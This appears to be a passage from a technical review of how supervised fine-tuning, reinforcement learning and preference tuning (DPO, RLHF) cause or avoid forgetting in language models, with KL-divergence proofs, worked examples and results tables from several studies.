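In multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, the software can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, so the model only needs to rate the correct one highest. To solve a mathematics problem, however, the model has to write a long series of correct steps and put the result in the expected format. A change in how the model writes can therefore make it fail problems that it still has the knowledge to solve.

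The results for the bar exam fit this account. With the chosen SFT setting, the model's MMLU score barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.6%, while its mathematics score fell from 72.3% to 52.9%. The model had apparently kept its general knowledge but become worse at working through problems. However, the written and multiple-choice tests differ in the abilities they cover as well as in format, which confounds the comparison. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to separate lost knowledge from difficulty expressing it.

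Much of the average drop in Chen's 2025 results comes from tests with written answers, so it may reflect damage to how the model writes answers more than a loss of knowledge. The model still became worse to use, which is usually what a developer cares about.

### What remains of RL's advantage

Training on answers from outside the model does not make forgetting inevitable in SFT. Retuned SFT learned chemistry, tool use and MMLU from such answers with little or no forgetting on average. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both attribute RL's advantage to training on the model's own answers, which may still make forgetting less likely.

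RL's more durable advantage seems to be its tolerance of poorly chosen settings. In Chen's twelve comparisons, GRPO never lost more than 3.4 points, although the researchers had not searched for settings that preserve old abilities. SFT needed such a search to get close. This matters because no set of tests covers everything a deployed model can do. A developer who chooses SFT settings by testing nine abilities has some protection for those nine and for others that decline along with them, but not for abilities that decline independently.

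The evidence for this tolerance is better for SDFT than for RL. Joshi and colleagues ran SDFT across the same wide range of learning rates as SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues varied RL's settings too, but their curves include only the runs near the best trade-off, so they don't show how bad a poor RL run can be. Some RL runs do forget: ReMax lost 12.1 points in Lai's experiments. Joshi and colleagues list RL's sensitivity to its settings as an open question.

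The evidence that tuned SFT can match RL is also limited. It comes from four comparisons on two Llama models, and only one of the four showed a clear match. No one has rerun Lai's sequence of seven tasks, where SFT forgot heavily, with tuned SFT. All the language models in these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, making them far smaller than the largest models in use. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off for SFT from 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Joshi and colleagues found that retuning still helped at 14 billion. Both results provide little evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

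When both methods suit a task, developers may choose between them based on compute, because RL has to sample many answers to every question. A developer who already has training examples can reasonably start with SFT at several low learning rates, then turn to RL or SDFT if every rate at which the model learns the task also damages something important.

### Skills and new facts

Most of the tasks in these comparisons are skills: following instructions, solving puzzles, calling software tools, or reasoning about chemistry. MMLU tests knowledge, but RL can raise a model's score by helping it use knowledge it already has. None of the experiments taught a model about recent events and then measured what it had forgotten. The finding that RL forgets less is therefore of limited use for adding such facts, because ordinary RL would barely teach them.

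The bar exam comes closest to a factual update. The model learned from 1,501 questions with written explanations of the law, and many of the test questions were rewordings of these, so the score partly measures recall. Tuned SFT also did worst on this task. When the average drop was limited to 3 points, SFT achieved less than a third of the gain it could reach without the limit. This is only one task, but it suggests that low learning rates may work less well when a model has to learn unfamiliar material.

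In Lai's experiment with medical images, RL preserved more of the model's old abilities than SFT but learned much less. SFT raised accuracy on the images by about 40 points and GRPO, the RL method, by about 20. GRPO probably gained less because the model rarely produced the right answers on its own.

For the Halden update, the trainer can teach Marchetti's name by SFT with small batches and try several learning rates. The trainer should check recall of the new facts at each rate, since the lowest ones may not teach them.

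## Why training on the model's own outputs changes it less

Two of the groups that compared SFT and RL in 2025 concluded that RL forgets less because it trains on answers the model has just produced (on-policy training). Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this helps because it leads to a solution close to the original model. Chen and colleagues argue instead that it can shift one part of a model's behaviour while leaving the rest in place. Neither explanation easily accounts for the SFT runs that kept old abilities once the learning rate was low enough.

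### Forgetting and KL divergence on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The natural candidate is the change in a model's answers on old tasks, but a language model has too many old tasks to check. They found that the change on the new task was enough. They take questions $x$ from the new task $\mathcal{T}$ and average the divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the updated model $\pi$:

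$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

The larger this average, the more the model forgets. A developer can compute it during training without any data from old tasks.

Testing the idea takes hundreds of training runs, so the researchers used a small image classifier. The network first learned from 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. On the digits, it only had to get the parity right, so any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 6. Many output distributions were therefore equally accurate, much as a language model can word a correct answer in many ways. The researchers then trained the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

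In the RL runs, the network earned a reward for any digit of the right parity. In the SFT runs, Shenfeld and colleagues fixed the labels in advance. One version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while the other labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. The two SFT versions forgot different amounts at the same accuracy, and both forgot more than RL. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, one curve fitted all the runs and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models, a curve of the same kind explained 71%. The researchers attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

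Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well in the digit experiment.

| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 96% |
| KL divergence, updated model first | 93% |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 80% |
| Weight change, counting weights important to the old task more | 58% |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 58% |
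| Squared differences in output probabilities | 56% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 34% |

Weight change predicted forgetting poorly, even though many older methods limit forgetting by holding weights near their original values. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a claim that RL causes less forgetting because it changes only a few weights. They found that the updates were sparse because of bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds away very small changes. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed the same.

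A correlation can't show that divergence causes forgetting, so the researchers also manipulated the divergence. For each picture, they calculated the probability distribution closest to the original network's outputs that included only correct labels, and drew SFT labels from it. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. So in this experiment, the labels determined how much the network forgot, and the choice between SFT and RL made no further difference.

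### The nearest distribution that is always correct

The link between RL and small divergence starts from a simple lemma. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to a question, and let $S$ be the set of correct answers, with total probability $p(S)>0$. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct answers gives the filtered distribution

$$q^{*}(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(S)}\quad\text{for } y\in S,\qquad q^{*}(y)=0\ \text{otherwise.}$$

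Among all distributions that always give a correct answer, $q^{*}$ has the smallest divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ from the model.

To prove it, take any distribution $q$ that is always correct. All its probability lies in $S$, where $p(y)=p(S)\,q^{*}(y)$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{y\in S}q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(S)\,q^{*}(y)}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^{*})+\ln\frac{1}{p(S)}$$

The last term is the same for every $q$. The first is never negative and equals zero only when $q=q^{*}$, which completes the proof.

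Suppose a model has four answers to a question, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the second and third are correct. Filtering out the wrong answers leaves the second with probability 2/3 and the third with 1/3, at a divergence of $\ln(1/0.45)\approx 0.80$ from the original model. If a trainer instead writes labels that always give the third answer, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.15)\approx 1.90$. Both targets contain only correct answers, so the extra 1.10 comes from the trainer's preference for one correct answer over the other.

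RL with a reward of 1 or 0 resembles repeated filtering. Each update makes the correct answers in the sample more probable, which is an SFT step towards the filtered distribution, and the model then samples again. Shenfeld and colleagues describe this as two alternating steps:

$$q_t=\arg\min_{q\in P^{*}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_t),\qquad \pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,\pi)$$

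Here $P^{*}$ is the set of distributions that are always correct, and $\Pi$ is the set that the model can represent. The first step filters the current model's answers, and the second fits the model to what remains. Their theorem gives the limit of this process:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\pi_t=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi\cap P^{*}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Even without a KL penalty, the model ends up as the closest to the original of all the always-correct models it could become.

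The theorem needs strong assumptions. The set of possible answers is finite, the model gives one answer and receives a reward of 1 or 0, and the fits are either exact or have errors that add up to a finite total across all fits. $\Pi$ must be an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class of distributions to which neural networks generally don't belong. Every member of $\Pi$ must give every answer some probability, and one member must always be correct. Taken literally, the last two conditions conflict whenever a wrong answer exists, so the theorem can only describe a limit that training approaches.

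Real training also takes a small step instead of the complete fit the theorem assumes. In a model with one adjustable score per answer, an ordinary policy-gradient step raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability. In the example, the second answer's score rises twice as fast as the third's, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't stay at 2:1. But even if the model ended up always giving the second answer, the divergence would be $\ln(1/0.30)\approx 1.20$, still well below 1.90. RL in practice should therefore end near the closest solution without quite reaching it.

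The theorem minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, with the updated model first, but the best predictor of forgetting is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, with the original model first. This mismatch is probably minor. The theorem's direction predicted forgetting nearly as well, and for a model that can represent any distribution, both directions have the same nearest solution at a given accuracy. With the original model first, the divergence is infinite if a wrong answer's probability falls to zero, so suppose that the updated model in the example still gives wrong answers 1% of the time, in their old proportions. The divergence is then 1.85 if the correct answers keep their 2:1 ratio, and 2.94 if the model gives the third answer 98% of the time and the second 1%. As before, keeping the ratio gives the smaller divergence. A neural network can't represent every distribution, so the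 two directions may have different nearest solutions.

A larger gap is that the theorem covers only the question being trained. It doesn't explain why a small change in answers about digits should protect knowledge of clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they have no mechanism for this. They offer two pieces of indirect evidence. In the digit network, training steps that caused a larger KL change also tended to move the weights more directly towards worse clothing recognition. In a language model, they compared internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

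### The model's own answers and its mistakes

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Either difference could help explain why RL changes the model less. To separate their effects, Shenfeld and colleagues used four objectives to train on chemistry questions.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
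| Outside source | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce is SFT on the current model's correct answers. SimPO is a preference-tuning loss that makes correct answers more probable relative to wrong ones. For SimPO, the correct answers were the SFT examples, and the wrong answers came from another model.

1–0 Reinforce preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, even though it doesn't penalise mistakes. SimPO does penalise them, but it trains on fixed data and behaved like SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, also reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model. Penalising mistakes therefore seems to contribute little, at least on this one task. In the experiments on recall of stored facts, SFT on freshly sampled correct answers also did nearly as well as GRPO.

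### Why RL was expected to forget more

Before these experiments, researchers had a good theoretical reason to expect the opposite result. SFT minimises the forward KL, which pushes the model to spread its probability over all the peaks of the target distribution. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, which penalises answers that are improbable under the target. The model can avoid this penalty by concentrating its probability on a single peak. On this reasoning, SFT should preserve old behaviour while RL replaces it with new behaviour.

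Chen and colleagues tested this reasoning with bell curves on a line. The target had an old peak at −3, which represented existing knowledge and held 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5 with the other 25%. They measured learning and forgetting by how much of each peak the model covered, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped training when coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9.

In the first simulation, the model was a single bell curve that started at the old peak and could only move or change width. Coverage of the old peak fell by 0.64 with forward KL, which represents SFT, and by 0.70 with reverse KL, so SFT forgot slightly less, as the theory predicted.

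In the second simulation, the model had two curves, one near the old peak and a spare at 0.5. Training with forward KL reduced the model's coverage of the old peak by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the other largely intact. The SFT data came only from the new peak, so the loss fell whenever probability moved away from the old peak. The RL samples came from both of the model's curves, and the curve near the old peak already matched the target. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble this second case because they already have many separate behaviours.

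In the simulation, a learning rate fifteen times lower prevented catastrophic forgetting under forward KL, but training then failed to reach the new peak in the time allowed. RL also began to lose the old peak when Chen and colleagues started the spare curve between 4 and 6 units from the new peak, instead of the 3 units used in the main simulation. By analogy, RL should protect less against forgetting when the new task is very unlike anything the model already does.

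Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-peak picture into a set of proofs. In the simplest version the peaks don't overlap, the model already has both shapes right, and training can change only the weight $\beta$ that it gives the old peak. The SFT loss on new data alone is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta)=\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

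which keeps falling until $\beta$ reaches zero. The model discards behaviour that it had represented perfectly. For RL, with a target that gives the old peak a share $\alpha$, the loss is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\beta\,\|\,p_\alpha)=\beta\ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

which is zero at $\beta=\alpha$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.75, the RL loss is already zero, but the SFT loss is 1.39 and training will push $\beta$ down. When the peaks do overlap slightly, RL can also shift the position of the old one, but the pull shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. At a distance of six, this factor is about 0.01.

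The two losses have different targets, which weakens the comparison. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, point out that the SFT target contains only new behaviour, while the RL target also includes the old. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan themselves show that SFT keeps a share $\lambda$ of the old behaviour if a share $\lambda$ of its training data is old. The result therefore depends at least as much on what the target contains as on the direction of the divergence. A KL penalty gives RL a target that includes the old behaviour, but Shenfeld's models kept their old abilities without a KL penalty, a case the proof doesn't cover.

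The two-peak model also simplifies how old and new behaviour compete. In the simulation, both belong to a single probability distribution, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so learning to answer chemistry questions doesn't have to make its answers about poetry less likely. Any harm to those answers must come through the weights that both tasks share.

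### Removing parts of RL

If RL forgets little because it trains on on-policy data, it should still forget little when its other components are removed. Chen and colleagues first removed the KL penalty. This barely changed the balance between gains on the target task and losses on other tasks, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

Lai and colleagues also trained a model on their sequence of seven image tasks without the penalty, and its final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 60.0% with the penalty. But training became unstable in the later tasks, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The model also reported objects that weren't in an image more often. On a test of this problem, it scored 74.2% when it reasoned before answering, compared with 88.5% for the model trained with the penalty. The penalty doesn't explain most of RL's advantage,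 but developers still have reason to keep it.

Chen and colleagues then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage. The table shows the gain on the new task and then the drop on other tasks, both in percentage points.

| Model and new task | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
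| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE forgot little in most cases, which suggests that low forgetting doesn't require an advantage estimate. However, they also learned much less than models trained with GRPO on several tasks, and a model that learns little has less opportunity to forget. On instruction following with Llama, where the two methods' gains were closest, REINFORCE caused more than twice as much forgetting as GRPO, so the advantage estimate may still help reduce forgetting.

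Lai and colleagues give a central role to the way GRPO scores each answer relative to the others sampled for the same question. If the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, no answer scores above or below the average, so GRPO doesn't change the weights. SFT changes the weights for every example, including those the model has already mastered and those far beyond its ability. Lai and colleagues argue that these unnecessary updates damage old knowledge.

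The REINFORCE results are evidence against half of this account. With a raw reward of 1, REINFORCE keeps updating on questions the model always gets right, yet the model still forgot little. The other half is harder to rule out, because neither REINFORCE nor 1–0 Reinforce gets a learning signal from questions the model always fails. When Lai and colleagues discarded such questions before GRPO training, they removed about half the data and cut training time by 44%, but forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5. On a shorter sequence of two tasks, discarding these questions did cause less forgetting than discarding the same number at random. The researchers describe their explanation as empirically motivated and leave a proof to future work.

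### How fresh the answers need to be

Sampling new answers before every update takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues therefore tested Iterative-SFT, which samples answers at the start of each pass through the data and runs SFT on the correct ones. They trained two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on instruction following and MMLU. Iterative-SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on outside answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an earlier GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit of sampling before every update by sampling once per pass.

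Sampling answers only once, before training, did not prevent forgetting. Self-SFT trains on correct answers from the original model, which by the lemma come from the always-correct distribution nearest to that model. Yet training Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU with Self-SFT lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. This appears to contradict Shenfeld's account.

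The likely reason is that the model didn't end up at the distribution its examples came from. Self-SFT used at most five sampled answers per question, too few to represent the range of texts the model might have written. Two passes at a high learning rate then taught it those particular texts. The divergence from the original model was 39.3 for Self-SFT and 4.1 for GRPO. The digit experiment had only ten possible outputs, so a modest number of labels could represent the target well. In a language model, fresh samples help because each batch reflects how the model currently answers, which makes it harder to overfit a few examples.

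### Where the KL rule fails

Chen and colleagues also checked Shenfeld's rule on two of their own models. Each cell in the table gives the drop on other tasks in percentage points, then the KL divergence on the new task, with the original model as the first argument.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
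| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instruction following | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

GRPO has both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row, as the rule predicts. Between the two SFT methods, however, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. Across all the runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

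Part of the problem is that this calculation pools tasks whose divergences differ greatly in scale. GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in Llama with no drop in score, while Self-SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of only 3.0 in Qwen and a 14-point drop. The estimates also come from only 100 questions per task. The rule may still be useful for comparing runs on the same task, but a developer can't rely on one safe divergence limit for every update.

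Joshi and colleagues used SFT on outside answers with low learning rates and small batches, and some of their models forgot almost nothing. They trained one model on chemistry, tool use and the bar exam in turn without catastrophic forgetting. These results contradict the claim that learning without forgetting requires on-policy data, but they don't contradict the KL rule, because small steps may have kept the models close to where they began. Joshi and colleagues don't try to explain why SFT causes forgetting. Measuring the divergence of their runs would be a good test of Shenfeld's account. If it is right, the runs with low learning rates and small batches should have moved much less than the more aggressive runs at similar accuracy.

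If they did, on-policy sampling would be one of several ways to keep a model close to the original. Its practical advantage would be that it depends less on choosing the right settings, as Joshi and colleagues found for SDFT.

### Correct examples that also teach style

The KL rule and the two-peak model don't explain how training on a correct example can make a model give wrong answers elsewhere. Liang and colleagues propose that an example teaches a model both the content of an answer and a way of expressing it. "4" and "four" are both correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may nearly always write one of them. SFT trains the model to copy this preference, while a reward for correctness gives both answers the same score.

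They analyse a simple model that answers with a single token. Each prompt is a list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}$, and the correct answer is one of two classes, such as yes or no. Each class has $M$ tokens that express it in different styles. The model scores each token by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the prompt, then outputs the token with the highest score. All tasks share the same rule for choosing the class but differ in their typical prompts and in the teacher's preferred style.

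Liang and colleagues split each token's weights into the average for its class, which represents content, and the token's deviation from that average, which represents style. For the content part, SFT and RL push in the same direction on any given prompt. They differ in the style part. Starting from a model with no preference among styles, the average first SFT step changes the style weights $\boldsymbol{\beta}_a$ of token $a$ by

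$$\Delta\boldsymbol{\beta}_a=\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\rho_a-\frac{1}{M}\Big)\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

plus a part along the direction that determines the correct class. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\rho_a$ is how often the teacher uses token $a$ when its class is correct, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average prompt of the new task. If there are two styles and the teacher uses one of them 90% of the time, its weights change by $0.2\,\eta\,\boldsymbol{\mu}$. That token now scores higher on any prompt that resembles the new task's average prompt, whether or not its class is correct.

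This can change the answer to an old question. Suppose the teacher's outputs always express "yes" in the same way but express "no" in several ways. Training raises the score of the favoured "yes" token a lot, but each "no" token gains only a little. On an old prompt that resembles the new task, "yes" may then outscore a correct "no". RL avoids this in the model because it rewards every correct style equally, so the styles remain tied.

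The researchers prove that when SFT and RL both start from perfect accuracy on the old task, SFT makes errors on it for part of training while RL makes none. The proof requires the average prompt to be nonzero and the teacher's preference to be stronger in one class than in the other. If SFT continues for long enough with small steps, its errors shrink back to zero. In simulations with eight tasks in a row, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared when the teacher used all styles equally or the average prompt was zero, as long as each update averaged over thousands of prompts. With only 25 prompts per task, SFT still made more errors.

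This model differs a lot from a language model, which writes many tokens, isn't linear and already has strong stylistic preferences before the update. Many RL rewards also include points for format, so they depend partly on style. Still, the account fits some results from larger experiments. Training on Shenfeld's two sets of digit labels caused different amounts of forgetting, even though both sets were equally correct. The account could also help explain why performance fell more on written answers than on multiple choice in the tuning experiments.

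### The change that a new fact requires

All these explanations depend on a task having many correct answers, so that training can settle on one close to what the model already does. A new fact leaves training less choice. By the lemma, a model that always answers correctly must differ from the original by at least $\ln(1/p(S))$ on that question, whatever the training method. If the original model already names Lindqvist a quarter of the time, the minimum is 1.39. If it names Marchetti one time in a million, the minimum is 13.8.

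The trainer can still choose the wording around the name. If a person or a stronger model writes the answers, the model being updated has to learn both Marchetti's name and an unfamiliar style. If it writes the answers itself, with the news article in its prompt, most of the wording will already be probable and the main change will be the name. Both the KL account and the style account suggest that this should cause less forgetting, and it takes little more work than ordinary SFT.

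## Preference tuning and the abilities it costs

In most of the RL experiments described so far, the model being trained generated the answers, and a program checked them against known solutions. Preference tuning instead uses judgements about which of two answers is better, and those answers often come from other models. Findings about RL on checkable tasks may therefore not apply to preference tuning.

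### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used them to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with SFT on contractors' written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on every pair within each ranking. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scored its answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits the size of each update, made high-scoring answers more likely, while a KL penalty kept the model near its starting point.

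The last step, PPO, is on-policy, but the reward model was trained mostly on answers from the earlier supervised models. As PPO changes how the model writes, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. The contractors who judged the answers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so their judgements are also noisy.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler route to the same goal. For a question $x$, RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

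$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This is because the quantity to maximise equals $\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the formula can then be solved for the reward:

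$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The preference formula behind the reward model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

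The trainer needs no reward model and no new samples, only a file of pairs.

Suppose a model is asked who runs Halden, and it gives Okafor a probability of 0.70, Lindqvist 0.25 and Marchetti, the correct answer, 0.001. The trainer supplies one pair, with Marchetti preferred to Okafor, and sets $\beta$ to 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The table compares two possible results of training.

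| | Marchetti | Okafor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Marchetti doubles, Okafor halves | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Marchetti halves, Okafor falls a hundredfold | 0.0005 | 0.007 | 0.52 |

In the last row, the logarithms of the two ratios are −0.69 and −4.61. The difference of 3.91, multiplied by 0.1, gives a loss of 0.52. This is the lowest loss in the table, even though the correct answer has become less likely. Nearly all the probability taken from Okafor could have gone to Lindqvist, another wrong answer.

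### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

By 2024, papers led by Pal, Yuan, Rafailov, Tajwar, Pang and Liu had all reported that in real training, too, preferred answers often lose probability along with the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and reduced it to a very simple case by training models with DPO on a single prompt whose preferred and rejected answers were one token each.

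Preference tuning lowered the probability of the preferred token in every run. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. This did no real harm, because variants such as "yes" became more likely. But training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

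They attribute this to answers sharing the model's internal representations. A language model scores each possible next token by the overlap between its internal state and that token's direction. Suppose the state has two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, and the directions are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No" and (−1.5, 1) for "Never". Training that prefers "No" to "Never" moves the state along the difference between them, (0.5, −1). Adding this difference to the state changes the score of "Yes" by +0.5, "No" by −0.5 and "Never" by −1.75. The loss falls because "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO has no preference signal for an answer that never appears in the training pairs. If such an answer becomes more likely, the loss doesn't directly push it back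 down.

The effect can damage the behaviour the training is meant to strengthen. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

To find the pairs responsible, they add up the model's internal states over the tokens of each answer, giving $H_c$ for the preferred answer and $H_r$ for the rejected one, and compute

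$$\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\|H_c\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. Removing high-scoring pairs largely prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term for the preferred answer to the training loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links the effect to pairs of similar answers, and finds that preferred answers become less probable on test questions as well as training questions.

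### The alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of other abilities through preference tuning the "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues measured it by comparing InstructGPT models with GPT-3. The table gives some results for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, using prompts that included worked examples. Reading scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the translation score measures overlap with a reference translation.

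| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation, % correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF lowered all five scores, four of them by much more than SFT alone did. PPO started from a different model than the SFT model in the table, one trained with only two passes through the written answers instead of 16 and with 10% pre-training text mixed in. That starting model had probably forgotten even less, so most of the loss at this size seems to come from the RL step, even though that step was on-policy and had a KL penalty.

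This is a substantial exception to the finding that RL forgets less than SFT. The reward may explain it, because a reward model scores length, tone and layout as well as correctness. If Liang and colleagues are right that training on style damages old answers, RLHF loses part of the protection against forgetting that RL on checkable tasks has.

Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding pre-training text to the RL step. Each update combined the PPO gradient with the gradient for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data, the latter multiplied by 27.8. They used eight pre-training examples for every RL answer, which doubled the training time. Scores on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag returned to GPT-3's level or above, although SQuADv2 stayed below GPT-3 when the prompt had no worked examples, at 59.9 against 64.3. Translation and DROP scores recovered only partly. Contractors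 liked the model's answers about as much as before.

A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. When the researchers raised it to a hundred times its usual strength on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reward fell sharply and scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not recover. The penalty measures change only on the prompts used for RL, which were mostly customer requests, so it does not directly constrain how the model reads a passage or translates French.

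*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported a more favourable result at Anthropic. RLHF lowered the average score of small models on general tests but raised that of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, an improvement the paper called an "alignment bonus". This was consistent with an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which reported that modest interventions did not harm large models.

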